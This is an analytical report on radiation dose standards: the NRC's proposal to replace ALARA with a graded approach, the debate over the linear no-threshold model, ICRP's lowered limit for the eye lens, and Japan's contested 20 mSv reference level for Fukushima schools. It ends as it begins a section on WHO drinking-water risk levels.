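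The companies' high valuations are evidence that optimization often goes further than the NRC's calculations require, but weaker evidence that regulators force companies to overspend. A plant may have its own reasons to pay more, such as keeping experienced welders available for the next shutdown or avoiding lawsuits.

As a milder remedy, the NRC could have declared that a company which applies the official dollar value has done what is reasonable. It decided instead that clarifying the intent of ALARA would not solve the problem permanently. That is a fair objection to another reminder to be reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to a fixed price per person-millisievert, which would give companies and inspectors the same point at which to stop reducing doses.

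### The linear assumption at low doses

The case for paying to avoid a fraction of a millisievert depends on the linear no-threshold assumption. If doses below some threshold did no harm, a shield that reduced doses already below it would waste money. If the risk were linear but half as steep as ICRP estimates, the first layer of lead would be worth $4,680 and the plant should not buy it.

Direct evidence cannot settle whether doses this low add to cancer risk, because the expected effect is so small compared with ordinary cancer. About 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers (those other than leukaemia and other blood cancers). At 4% per sievert, a year at the average measurable dose of 1.6 mSv would add about 0.006 percentage points. Differences in smoking or diet between two groups of workers could easily hide an effect of that size or create a false one. In a passage that the NRC quotes,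 ICRP says that at a few tens of millisieverts and below, population studies generally cannot show whether there is an added risk.

Critics therefore call the assumption unproven, and at these doses they are right. They also argue that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, so a linear estimate may exaggerate the risk even after ICRP halved it. The NRC complains that such corrections have not, in practice, changed the limits or the habit of trying to reduce very small doses.

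Defenders, including the NRC's staff in 2012, have replied that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm. The staff considered both unlikely. The body's later defences against tumours can also fail, and the staff saw no reason for them to work better against tumours caused by radiation than against others. A 2020 analysis of studies at doses of 100 mSv or less concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. The NRC itself notes that this is far below the American limit of 50 mSv a year.

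The defenders of the linear model have the stronger case. A regulator has to assume some relation between dose and risk, and the NRC found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for regulatory use. But the uncertainty is a good reason to limit spending on reducing the smallest doses. Even the ICRP warned in 1977 that people should use risk estimates with great caution when choosing between alternatives, because the true risk at low doses may be smaller than the linear assumption implies.

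### The order to the NRC and the memo at the Department of Energy

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold assumption and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary. The order's wider aim is to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC cites competition in energy-intensive technologies such as AI as one reason for acting urgently.

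The Department of Energy (DOE), which regulates its own reactors and some that contractors run for it, seemed to move first. Camacho (2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended the department's use of ALARA on 9 January (*DOE kills radiation safety standard*). A week later a spokesperson denied it, saying, "As of now, ALARA standards have not been removed or modified" (Exchange Monitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*).

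The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the memo announced a change that the department had not yet made. *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026) describes the memo as telling staff that DOE "would be eliminating" the standard from its practices and regulations, and cites a follow-up report of 21 January that ALARA remained in force. The American Institute of Physics, however, describes DOE as having eliminated the requirement from its regulations. The memo shows what the department intended, but the public accounts conflict on whether and when its rules changed.

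### What the NRC has proposed

The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it on 15 July. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says that the proposal, if it becomes final, will be the most significant revision of the American radiation standards since 1991. The NRC kept the linear model as the best available basis for regulation and rejected a fixed safe dose for cancer as unsupported by the evidence. It also left the basic limits unchanged, although an Idaho National Laboratory report had urged the government to raise them as well as end ALARA, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

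The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which a company must take additional precautions as doses rise past set levels below the limit. Guidance would include suggested levels and precautions for each, such as shielding or extra planning. Companies could keep their existing programmes.

The limits would also become more flexible. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their employer took specified steps and kept their doses within multi-year limits. Companies could apply case by case for higher limits for members of the public. The NRC's chairman has said that the dose limits "remain unchanged", which is true of the numbers but leaves out these exceptions.

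The NRC maintains that the graded approach is a form of optimization and so satisfies the international safety standards. This is doubtful, because the stated purpose of the graded approach is to keep doses within the limit, whereas optimization means lowering doses that are already within the limit where reasonable. In the valve example, nobody would come close to 50 mSv, so a company concerned only with the limit would have no reason to buy even the first layer of lead. Whether it had to buy any would depend on the levels in the final guidance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model while removing the principle that follows from it.

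The change matters more in the United States than it would elsewhere, because the American limit for workers is so high. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to do the preparatory work for lowering it. In 2016 they dropped a wider revision of the radiation rules, concluding that the existing framework, which included ALARA, protected workers and the public adequately. Without ALARA, workers' main legal protection would be a limit that ICRP has considered too high since 1990.

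The expected savings are small, given that critics blame the principle for holding back an industry. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, and state and federal regulators nearly $1 million more. Even if all of industry's savings went to the country's 93 power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, which might include cheaper designs for new reactors.

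The NRC values radiation dose at $520 per person-mSv, so about 20,000 extra person-mSv a year would cancel out the combined savings of $10.5 million. That is 30% of the collective dose the NRC recorded for 2024, and adjusting the $520 for inflation since 2014 would lower the break-even point. Doses may not rise nearly that much, since most plants already have the equipment and habits that keep them low. The result might differ for a new plant designed without the duty to optimize.

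Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and AIP reported that speakers at a meeting expected the NRC's final rules in November. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC completed under the order lets companies applying for reactor licences use test data from government demonstration projects. But no final radiation rule had appeared by early December, so ALARA is still the law for the companies that the NRC regulates.

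## Radiation: the cut in the dose limit for the lens of the eye

ICRP has kept its whole-body limits of 1 mSv and 20 mSv a year since 1990, but in April 2011 it lowered the recommended limit for the lens of a worker's eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year. New studies had suggested that cataracts, in which the lens turns cloudy, could follow much smaller doses than ICRP had assumed. The European Union, Canada and Japan have since changed their rules to match, but the United States has not.

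Interventional cardiologists are one group that needs a separate limit for the lens. They repair hearts by threading instruments through blood vessels, using live X-ray images to see what they are doing. They stand next to the patient, whose body scatters some of the X-rays. A lead apron keeps their whole-body dose low but does not cover their eyes.

### Limits for harms with a threshold

Limits meant to prevent cataracts work differently from limits on cancer risk. ICRP assumes that no dose is safe from cancer, but it classes cataracts as tissue reactions, injuries that appear only above a threshold dose and become more severe as the dose rises. A limit that keeps people below the threshold should prevent them altogether, so if the estimated threshold falls, the limit has to fall too.

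ICRP Publication 118 (Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues, 2012, *ICRP Statement on Tissue Reactions and Early and Late Effects of Radiation*) defines the threshold for an injury such as cataracts as the dose at which about 1% of exposed people develop it. For cataracts, that dose depends on how long researchers follow those people, because cataracts take longer to appear after smaller doses. The threshold is also a total dose, which a worker may build up over decades, whereas the dose limit is yearly.

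Researchers measure doses to the lens in gray (Gy), the energy that a kilogram of tissue absorbs. For X-rays and gamma rays, 1 Gy to the lens is equal to 1 Sv. Before 2011, ICRP put the threshold for cataracts that impair vision at 5 Gy for a single exposure and above 8 Gy for a dose spread over years. The old limit was consistent with this, since a worker who received 150 mSv in each of 47 years would have stayed below 8 Gy:

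47 × 0.15 Sv = 7.05 Sv

### The studies behind the change

The old thresholds came from early studies of atomic bomb survivors and radiotherapy patients. Most of these studies ended too soon to detect slow-growing cataracts and included few people with doses below a few gray. When ICRP revised its recommendations in 2007, it kept the lens limit but warned that it might have to revise its judgment on the eye. By then, newer studies suggested a much lower threshold. In May 2009 Germany's radiation protection commission, SSK (2009), concluded that the threshold was very probably below 0.8 Gy. Two months later Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009), in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*, told the British authorities that the new data were incompatible with ICRP's view, but advised keeping the 150 mSv limit until ICRP had finished its review.

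The best evidence of actual harm came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Neriishi and colleagues (2007) found that 12.7% of 3,761 survivors had had cataract surgery when studied more than 50 years after the bombings. The odds of having had surgery were 39% higher at a dose of 1 Gy than at zero. Their best estimate of the threshold was 0.1 Gy, with a 95% confidence interval from below zero to 0.8 Gy. The data ruled out a threshold of 5 Gy but could not show that any threshold existed. A 2010 analysis of new operations among the survivors estimated the threshold at 0.45 to 0.5 Gy. The survivors received their doses almost instantly, which limits the use of this evidence in setting a dose limit for workers.

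For doses spread over a longer period, ICRP relied heavily on studies of the people who cleaned up after the Chernobyl accident. Worgul and colleagues (2007) examined the eyes of 8,607 of these workers 12 and 14 years after the accident. Their average age at the first examination was only 45, but about 20% had early opacities, small cloudy areas that do not usually affect sight. These were more common at higher doses. The estimated thresholds ranged from 0.34 to 0.5 Gy, and no confidence interval extended above 0.7 Gy. The link between dose and more advanced opacities was not statistically significant, perhaps because so few people had them. Because 94% of the workers had received less than 0.4 Gy, only about 500 had doses near or above the estimated thresholds.

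Interventional cardiologists are the workers most affected by the limit, but studies of them provide the least information about the threshold. In an IAEA pilot study, doctors examined 116 cardiologists, nurses and technicians. They found opacities at the back of the lens, the kind most typical of radiation, in 38% of the cardiologists, 21% of the other staff and 12% of an unexposed comparison group. None was disabling. The cardiologists were five years older than the comparison group, though Stewart and colleagues doubt that age explains a threefold difference. Without eye protection, the cardiologists would have received an estimated average of 6 Sv over their careers, 12 times the new threshold. The study is good evidence that the job can damage the lens, but the estimated doses are too high to show whether the threshold is 0.5 Gy or 3 Gy. A similar Malaysian study found opacities in 29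 of 56 cardiologists and 2 of 22 unexposed people, but the comparison group was so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

There was some evidence against a threshold of 0.5 Gy. Okladnikova and colleagues (1994) reported no radiation cataracts among 1,828 people with chronic radiation sickness from Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex. These people had accumulated doses of between 0.5 and 8 Gy, and doctors had followed some of them for 35 years. The report did not describe the eye examinations, and the doctors may have counted only severe cataracts. But if they would have noticed serious loss of sight, the result is hard to reconcile with that threshold for disabling cataracts from doses received slowly.

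Stewart and colleagues concluded that the studies agreed well enough to justify a threshold of 0.5 Gy, whether the dose is received at once or over a career. The case is strong for single doses. For slow exposure, which a workers' limit mostly controls, they admitted that the evidence consisted largely of minor opacities and that a threshold was difficult to judge. Animal experiments suggested that the threshold might be higher when the dose is spread out.

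### From 0.5 Gy to 20 mSv

The new limit is the same as the whole-body limit for workers, including the five-year averaging and the ceiling of 50 mSv in any one year. ICRP's five-paragraph statement gives the new threshold and then the new limit, with no calculation to connect them. A worker at the old limit would have reached 0.5 Gy in a little over three years. At 20 mSv a year it takes 25 years, and over a full career the total is still well above the threshold:

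47 × 0.020 Sv = 0.94 Sv

Keeping the total lens dose below 0.5 Gy over 47 years would require a limit of about 10.6 mSv a year. The 20 mSv limit therefore does not guarantee that the dose stays below the threshold, as a limit for a threshold harm is supposed to. ICRP relies on optimization to make up the difference and explicitly recommended it for that purpose.

ICRP left the lens limit for the public at 15 mSv a year. In theory, someone who received that dose every year would reach a total of 0.5 Gy in their thirties. ICRP considered this highly improbable, because the whole-body limit of 1 mSv a year also applies and few situations expose only the eyes.

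The same review put the threshold for heart disease and stroke at about 0.5 Gy as well, but ICRP set no new limit for them. Circulatory disease causes 30 to 50% of deaths in most developed countries, which makes a small effect of radiation hard to detect, and it was unclear how radiation would cause the disease. ICRP instead warned doctors that some complex procedures could give patients' hearts or brains a dose of about 0.5 Gy.

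### Objections from the profession

The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), a federation of professional societies, surveyed its members on the change. Only 12 of its 48 societies replied, though these included most of the larger ones. *Report of Task Group on the implications of the implementation* (Broughton, Cantone and colleagues, 2013) recorded complaints that ICRP and the IAEA had hurried and allowed too little time for consultation.

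The criticism that ICRP acted hastily is only partly fair, because it had announced in 2007 that it might change its position, and German and British advisers had publicly questioned the old threshold two years before the cut. The complaint about consultation is stronger. ICRP had asked for comments on the scientific report, but it released the statement containing the new limit (ICRP, 2011) before taking those comments into account. It approved the report in October 2011, six months after the limit.

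Some societies also objected that the evidence concerned changes in the lens that may never cause anyone problems. That is a reasonable criticism of the Chernobyl and cardiology studies. ICRP answered that early opacities may eventually grow into cataracts that impair vision. Researchers in Taiwan found that opacities in young people who had lived in radioactive buildings kept growing after they moved out, but Stewart and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagree about whether all opacities progress. The objection applies much less to the study of survivors, which counted cataract operations.

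Others asked why a treatable condition should have the same limit as fatal cancer. Surgeons can replace a cloudy lens, whereas ICRP estimated in 1990 that a career at 20 mSv a year to the whole body carries a 3.6% chance of death from a radiation-induced cancer. ICRP uses the lens limit to try to prevent tissue reactions entirely, and the whole-body limit to reduce a cancer risk that it accepts it can't eliminate. But this justification is less convincing because a worker can stay within the lens limit every year and still exceed the threshold for cataracts over a whole career.

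Cost was the hardest objection to assess because the societies could not put a figure on it. They expected to pay for training, shielding and dosimeters, and perhaps for extra specialists if existing ones reached the limit. They also feared compensation claims and discrimination against job applicants who already had cataracts, since doctors cannot reliably distinguish cataracts caused by radiation from those caused by age. However, hospitals already had access to effective protection but used it inconsistently. *Occupational dose constraints for the lens of the eye* (2016) estimates that British interventional cardiologists receive at most about 21 mSv a year without lead glasses. Glasses cut the dose by a factor of at least three, to about 7 mSv, so these doctors can meet the new limit with fairly simple equipment.

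### How long adoption took

| Date | Step | Time since ICRP's statement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | ICRP recommends an average of 20 mSv a year | – |
| Late 2011 | The IAEA includes the limit in an interim edition of its Basic Safety Standards (final edition 2014) | Under a year |
| December 2013 | The European Union adopts the limit in Directive 2013/59/Euratom | Nearly 3 years |
| February 2018 | Deadline for EU member states to put the directive into national law | Nearly 7 years |
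| January 2021 | Canada's new limit takes effect | Nearly 10 years |
| 2021 | Japan amends its regulations | About 10 years |
| December 2026 | The United States still allows 150 mSv a year | More than 15 years |

The IAEA and the European Union adopted the lower limit quickly, partly because they were already revising their standards. In Japan, the government's Radiation Council did not recommend the change until March 2018, according to reference material from Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013, updated 2022). ICRP changed its recommendation four years after the 2007 studies, and Japan changed its law to match ten years after that.

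IRPA surveyed the profession again in 2019 and received 34 responses covering 44 countries. Cantone, Ginjaume and colleagues (2020), in *Report of IRPA task group on issues and actions taken*, counted 27 that intended to adopt 20 mSv and three that had no plans to move from 150 mSv. A few European countries were introducing a stricter version, with 20 mSv as the maximum in any single year.

In 2016 the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements recommended a limit of 50 mGy a year for the lens, which is a third of the American limit but two and a half times ICRP's. The NRC has adopted neither figure, and its 2026 proposal to keep the basic dose limits presumably includes the lens limit.

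### Measuring the dose to the eye

The lower limit mainly affected interventional cardiologists and radiologists, and the nurses and technicians who work beside them. Most radiation workers did not have to change anything. The nuclear industry expected little difficulty, apart from some work with radioactive material in glove boxes, where lens doses could exceed 20 mSv a year.

Hospitals first had to find out what dose these people were receiving. In 2013 Broughton and colleagues found that none of the societies knew of routine monitoring specifically for the lens. The most direct method is to wear a small dosimeter beside the eye, calibrated to measure the dose 3 mm below the surface, roughly the depth of the lens. Many hospitals instead use the easier method of estimating the dose from a badge worn at the collar, outside the apron. This estimate can be far off if the wearer turns or the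 badge moves. It also doesn't include the effect of lead glasses, which has to be accounted for separately.

By 2019, twenty of the countries that answered IRPA were using or trying out dosimeters near the eye. Four still relied on a single badge under the apron, which gives no useful information about the dose to the eyes. Seventeen expected trouble getting staff to wear eye dosimeters. A doctor who leaves the dosimeter in a drawer has a low recorded dose, so a hospital can appear to comply with the limit because it has not measured the exposure.

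### What could still change

Later surveys of interventional cardiologists again found lens changes that increase with dose and progress over time, according to Cantone and colleagues, though the early changes may not affect sight. These results support the decision to protect the lens better but do not establish the threshold dose for disabling cataracts after slow exposure.

ICRP also plans to change the unit. The present limit uses equivalent dose, in millisieverts, which multiplies the absorbed energy by a factor for the type of radiation. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021), in *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, point out that these factors reflect how effectively each type causes cancer and hereditary disease at low doses, not how it injures tissue. They conclude that limits for the lens and skin should use absorbed dose, in gray. The number would stay the same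 for a cardiologist exposed to X-rays but could change for someone exposed to neutrons. ICRP has yet to decide how to weight different types of radiation for tissue injuries. The current limits will remain until ICRP issues new general recommendations.

There may be no threshold dose below which radiation cannot cause cataracts. In animals, radiation does not cause cataracts if the cells at the front of the lens cannot divide, which suggests that a cataract might grow from the descendants of a single damaged cell. ICRP found no direct evidence of this and still assumes there is a threshold. Such evidence would imply that no dose to the lens is entirely safe, and ICRP would then have to decide how many cataracts are tolerable, as it already does for cancer.

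## Radiation: the 20 mSv reference level after Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and the accident forced more than 146,000 people from their homes. In April, Japan's government used an ICRP figure of 20 mSv a year to decide whether children in Fukushima Prefecture could play outside at school. The figure was within the range that ICRP recommends after an accident, but many parents saw it only as 20 times the legal limit for the public. Within six weeks, the government was aiming for 1 mSv at school.

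### Three situations and two ranges

ICRP divides exposure into planned, emergency and existing situations. Dose limits apply only in planned situations, such as the normal running of a reactor. An emergency calls for urgent action to prevent or reduce doses. In an existing situation, the radiation is already there when authorities decide what to do about it, as on land that stays contaminated for years after an accident. ICRP uses reference levels for emergency and existing situations, and in 2020 it revised the ranges it recommends after a nuclear accident.

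| Situation | Figure for the public in 2011 | Figure since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Limit of 1 mSv a year | Unchanged |
| Emergency | Reference level of 20–100 mSv, at once or over a year | Generally no more than 100 mSv for the whole emergency, and lower where possible |
| Existing | Reference level of 1–20 mSv a year | Lower half of the same range |

In its advice on emergencies, ICRP applied the reference level to the residual dose, the dose people still receive after evacuation, sheltering and other measures. A government should not normally plan for doses above that level, and should keep reducing doses that are already below it.

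Japan used 20 mSv as a reference level both during the emergency and for the period afterwards. Under the ranges in force in 2011, it was the strictest level for an emergency and the most lenient for the period that followed.

### How 20 mSv came to apply to playgrounds

The government chose 20 mSv a year for evacuation because it was the most cautious value in the emergency range, according to the Forestry Agency's *基準となる空間線量率について*. Schools outside the evacuation zones were due to run as normal, and on 19 April the education ministry (MEXT) and health ministry (MHLW) issued parallel notices on which schools and nurseries could use their grounds.

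MHLW's *福島県内の保育所等の園舎・園庭等の利用判断における暫定的考え方について* (2011) explains why the ministry applied an ICRP dose range to nurseries in Fukushima. ICRP allows one area to be treated as an emergency while another has moved on to the range for existing situations. On 21 March it had reminded governments that they could use 1–20 mSv a year once the emergency was under control. The ministry treated the nurseries as an existing situation and adopted that range as a provisional guide until about late August, adding that children's doses should be reduced as far as possible. The notice gives no reason for basing the restrictions on the top of the range instead of 5 or 10 mSv.

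A school cannot measure a yearly dose in April, so officials converted it into a dose rate in microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert) an hour. They assumed that a child spends eight hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden building, where the dose rate is 40% of the rate outside:

Outdoors: 3.8 × 8 = 30.4 microsieverts a day

Indoors: 3.8 × 0.4 × 16 = 24.3 microsieverts a day

(30.4 + 24.3) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv a year

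The same assumptions appear in MEXT's *운동장 등의 공간선량률 3.8μ Sv/h 의 학교 아동, 학생 등의 생활패턴에서* (2011), the Korean version of a 12 May paper. The 40% comes from IAEA guidance, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *毎時 3.8 マイクロシーベルト（μSv）を年間被ばく線量 20 ミリシーベルト（mSv）に相当すると考える根拠は何ですか*. The formula leaves out both the dose from radioactive material that people inhale or swallow and the decline in radiation as caesium decays and rain washes it away, on the assumption that the two cancel out.

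Schools could use their grounds as usual if the dose rate was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. At or above that rate, they were to limit outdoor activity to about an hour a day until two successive surveys gave lower readings. Thirteen schools were initially at or above the threshold. By 19 May none was, according to MEXT's *Results of Air Dose Rate Monitoring at Schools, etc., in Fukushima Prefecture* (2011).

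MEXT argued that real doses would be well below 20 mSv, because no child spends eight hours on the playground every day of the year and the rest in a wooden house beside it. Most schools are concrete, which blocks more radiation than wood. Dosimeter results that MEXT (2011) published seemed consistent with this. At the rates measured in late May and early June, the annual dose would be less than 0.5 mSv at 51 of 55 schools and more than 1 mSv at only one.

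But these estimates covered only time at school, eight hours a day for 200 days, which is less than a fifth of the year. Also, 30 of the 55 schools allowed no outdoor activities. The results are good evidence that a school day spent mostly indoors gave a small dose, but they could not show what dose children would receive if they played outside normally, or what they were receiving at home.

### The adviser who resigned and the parents who protested

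Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist at the University of Tokyo, had advised the Cabinet since 16 March. On 29 April he announced his resignation, blinking back tears, according to Time. It was a surprising protest from someone who had testified for the state in an important court case against atomic bomb survivors who wanted it to recognise more of their illnesses.

In his statement, translated in *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso's Resignation* (2012), Kosako accused the government of improvising and of withholding forecasts of where the radiation would spread. He argued that the standard for children on a normal school timetable should be close to the usual 1 mSv a year, or 5 mSv in exceptional cases. He would have tolerated 10 mSv at most, perhaps for a few months and with proper warnings. He pointed out that a dose of 20 mSv in a year was very rare even among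 Japan's 84,000 radiation workers.

The government replied that Kosako "misunderstands the situation", and Prime Minister Naoto Kan said it was consistently following the Nuclear Safety Commission's advice, The Hindu reported. The government was right on one point, because Kosako treated 20 mSv as a figure for emergencies lasting days or weeks, whereas ICRP's range for existing situations is meant for people who will live with contamination for years. His objection to using the top of that range for small children was much stronger, and the government did not answer it by saying that it was following the Commission's advice.

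Some critics overstated the danger. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group, said that 20 mSv gave a child a one in 200 risk of cancer, according to Time. ICRP's 2007 coefficient for the whole population gives a much lower figure:

0.020 Sv × 5.5% per Sv = 0.11%, or about one in 900

The gap is smaller than it looks, because children are more sensitive to radiation than the average person and the coefficient gives less weight to cancers that patients survive. Even a risk of one in 900 is 20 times the risk from a year of exposure at the public limit.

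By the end of April, 34,000 people and 800 groups had signed a petition against the figure. On 23 May, 70 parents from Fukushima and 650 supporters formed a human chain around the education ministry. The minister did not meet them, but an official did. FoE Japan's *福島の子どもたちに対する20ミリシーベルト問題 5/23文科省に対する要請行動* (2011), an account by one of the groups that organised the protest, reports that the official told them the ministry did not regard 20 mSv as a safety standard, was aiming for 1 mSv, and would review the policy after the summer holidays. The parents answered that their children could not wait, and asked for the 1 mSv aim in writing and for money to clean up the grounds.

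Four days later, MEXT (2011) kept 1–20 mSv as its guide but announced that it would aim to keep pupils' doses at school to 1 mSv or less that financial year. It also offered to pay for soil work wherever the playground reading was at least 1 microsievert an hour. Schools could bury the contaminated topsoil in one place or swap it with the cleaner soil underneath.

On 26 August the ministry lowered its guide for using school grounds from 3.8 to 1 microsievert an hour. Campaigners still considered this too high, since workplaces become radiation-controlled areas at 0.6, according to FoE Japan's *依然として高すぎる新「目安」*. They equated the new figure with about 9 mSv a year, which assumes a child is always outdoors. The ministry's original assumptions give 5.3 mSv. The campaigners' better argument was that the government should manage a child's total dose, including from food and time at home, because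 the 1 mSv aim covered only school.

### One number with three meanings

A dose of 20 mSv does the same damage whichever situation a regulator assigns it to, but ICRP's figures differ because the dose is much harder to avoid in some situations than in others. A reactor operator can keep neighbours' doses below 1 mSv by filtering discharges, and can shut the reactor down if that fails. Once caesium has settled on a town, lowering the dose means digging up gardens, keeping children indoors or moving families away.

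Workers, who choose their jobs and are paid for them, are limited to an average of 20 mSv a year. ICRP's reasons for setting a lower limit for the public applied fully to pupils in Fukushima, because they were children and had not chosen the exposure. The American radiation council NCRP (2013) noted that people could not understand why they were allowed 20 mSv a year after a reactor had failed when the limit beside a working one was 1 mSv. The risk from 20 mSv was the same as before the accident, although lower doses had become expensive to achieve.

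The way officials used the figure made it harder to accept. A reference level is supposed to be where the work of reducing doses starts, but in schools 3.8 microsieverts an hour worked more like a cutoff. A handout for parents on a school website in Koriyama, *保護者の皆様へ*, explained that schools below the line could operate as usual and advised people outside the evacuation zones not to worry too much. At the ministry, parents complained that schools had stopped trying to reduce exposure once the notice arrived. If the money for soil work had come with the notice in April, 20 mSv might have looked more like a starting point for reducing doses.

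### The harm done by moving people

The argument against a much stricter level is that evacuation itself harms people. By the end of April 2011, the unsafe evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes near the plant had caused 51 deaths that may have been preventable. Most of this evidence comes from a rushed operation in the first days, so it supports better planning more than any particular dose. But a lower threshold would have meant moving many more people. In a survey of 421,394 residents of the prefecture, excluding radiation workers, 38% had an estimated external dose of 1 mSv or more in the first four months. If Japan had evacuated everyone likely to exceed 1 mSv in a year, it would have moved at least 160,000 of the people surveyed, although some of them had already left.

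The same survey found an average of 0.8 mSv over the four months, and 99.4% of residents received less than 3 mSv. The UN committee UNSCEAR concluded in 2013 that no health effects attributable to radiation had appeared among the public. That is reassuring about large effects, but it could not have revealed small ones. Under the linear assumption, the survey doses correspond to about 19 cancers:

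421,394 × 0.0008 Sv × 5.5% per Sv ≈ 19

Among that many people, roughly 100,000 would be expected to die of cancer anyway.

GEPR (2012) went further in defending the government, arguing that the 1 mSv limit "has no scientific basis" and that an obsession with applying it in an emergency would create new health hazards, as had happened after Chernobyl. The warning is sound, because people who think any dose above 1 mSv is unsafe may give up homes, jobs and exercise to avoid a very small risk. But ICRP chose both 1 and 20 mSv by judging what risk was tolerable, so neither number is more scientific than the other. Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA Lives on the Line* made the opposite mistake when it told residents that science had proven that only doses above 100 mSv have health effects. Researchers have trouble detecting effects below that dose, but this does not prove that there are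 none.

### Cleaning up to 1 mSv

ICRP's long-term aim for Fukushima was 1 mSv a year, to be reached over a decade or more, according to slides published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. The government used the school formula to turn this into a reading for decontamination:

0.19 × (8 + 0.4 × 16) × 365 ≈ 1,000 microsieverts, or 1 mSv a year

Adding 0.04 for natural radiation gives 0.23 microsieverts an hour. Under the decontamination law, areas at or above that rate became priorities for detailed surveys, so the long-term goal for people's doses was also expressed as a rate that anyone with a meter could check.

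The reading of 0.23 microsieverts per hour is stricter than the goal of 1 mSv a year. The environment ministry acknowledges that people's measured doses are lower than the formula predicts, so a typical resident of a district at 0.23 receives less than 1 mSv a year from the accident. The formula was a sensible precaution in April 2011, when nobody had better data. Keeping it after dosimeter results became available meant that people could take a reading above 0.23 as a sign that the goal had been missed when it had been met.

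The lower target proved achievable, at least at schools. In 2016 staff measured doses at four decontaminated schools in Iwate, a prefecture further north where some areas were also contaminated enough to require surveys. Iwate Prefecture's *積算線量計による学校における年間放射線量の推計調査結果（平成28年度）* (2016) estimated doses at school of 0.07 to 0.16 mSv a year.

### What ICRP changed in 2020

ICRP revised its advice on nuclear accidents in Publication 146, *Radiological protection of people and the environment* (Kai, Homma and colleagues, 2020). For the long-term phase, it now recommends a reference level in the lower half of the 1–20 mSv range, with doses falling towards 1 mSv or below. Under the formula used in Japan, 10 mSv a year, the most that Kosako would have tolerated, would have set the playground threshold at 1.9 microsieverts an hour, half the April 2011 figure.

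The revision would not have settled the argument over schools, however. The lower half of the range applies only in the long-term phase, which begins once the authorities understand the contamination well enough. In April 2011 they were still mapping it. If they had classed the school districts as part of the continuing emergency, they could have set a reference level of up to 100 mSv for the whole of that period under the new advice, although ICRP tells governments to choose a lower one whenever possible. The reference level therefore depends heavily on when the emergency is judged to be over, which ICRP leaves to national authorities.

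Kai and colleagues also recommend a "co-expertise process", in which residents measure their own doses and work out with specialists how to reduce them. This addresses the failure in Fukushima more directly than a lower number does, because parents there learned of the decision only after it was made and had to travel to Tokyo to dispute it.

### Returning home, and the soil left over

Japan also used 20 mSv a year as the starting point for letting evacuees return, with further decontamination to follow. In 2013 more than 20,000 people faced many years away from home because doses in their districts exceeded that level. Two UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on human rights, objected to the criterion. Anand Grover, the rapporteur on the right to health, recommended in 2013 that the government advise people to return only when doses were below 1 mSv a year, and support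 them financially until then. In 2018 Baskut Tuncak, the rapporteur on hazardous substances, urged Japan to stop the return of children and women of childbearing age to areas above 1 mSv. The government replied that it was following ICRP.

ICRP's ranges permit a return at 20 mSv, but the rapporteurs were asking whether a family could afford to refuse. A risk that people may decline is easier to justify than one they must accept because their housing support is ending. Many families did stay away, whatever their reasons. Sato and Kawasaki (2019) found in *Current state and issues of schools in 12 municipalities* that, after the government lifted evacuation orders, elementary and junior high schools reopened in ten municipalities with far fewer pupils than before.

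Decontamination also left about 14 million cubic metres of soil in interim storage in Fukushima. By law, the government must dispose of it outside the prefecture by March 2045, but it does not plan to start selecting and surveying sites until about 2030, according to *Fukushima Holds About 14 Million Cubic Metres of Removed Soil* (Yokota, 2026). Even if a site opened in 2030, Japan would have to move nearly a million cubic metres a year to finish on time.

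The government hopes to reduce the problem by reusing soil. In 2025 the environment ministry issued guidelines that allow treated soil to be used outside Fukushima under certain conditions, according to udn Global's *福島輻射污染土的穢土轉生* (2026). Officials first used soil at 12 government sites in Tokyo, including the prime minister's office, from July 2025, as Japan Today's *Japan to reuse Fukushima cleanup soil in Miyagi, Saitama prefectures* (2026) reports. From 29 August 2026 they used about two cubic metres in total in flower beds at government buildings in Sendai and Saitama.

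Four days before the work in Sendai began, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, called reuse the key to meeting the deadline and asked ministries to find more sites, according to *福島県内除去土壌等の県外最終処分の実現に向けた再生利用等推進会議* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also asked them to explain the soil's safety more clearly and win wider public understanding.

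## Drinking water: the one-in-100,000 cancer risk level

WHO bases many of its drinking water values on a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). It called this level "arbitrarily selected" in 1984 and has used it ever since. WHO gave no argument for the level comparable to ICRP's long explanation of why it found some radiation risks too high to accept.

### Chemicals with a safe dose

For the many poisons with a safe dose, WHO doesn't need a cancer risk level. It starts from the tolerable daily intake (TDI), the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk. WHO converts this into a concentration with a simple formula:

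Guideline value = TDI × body weight × share allotted to water ÷ daily water consumption

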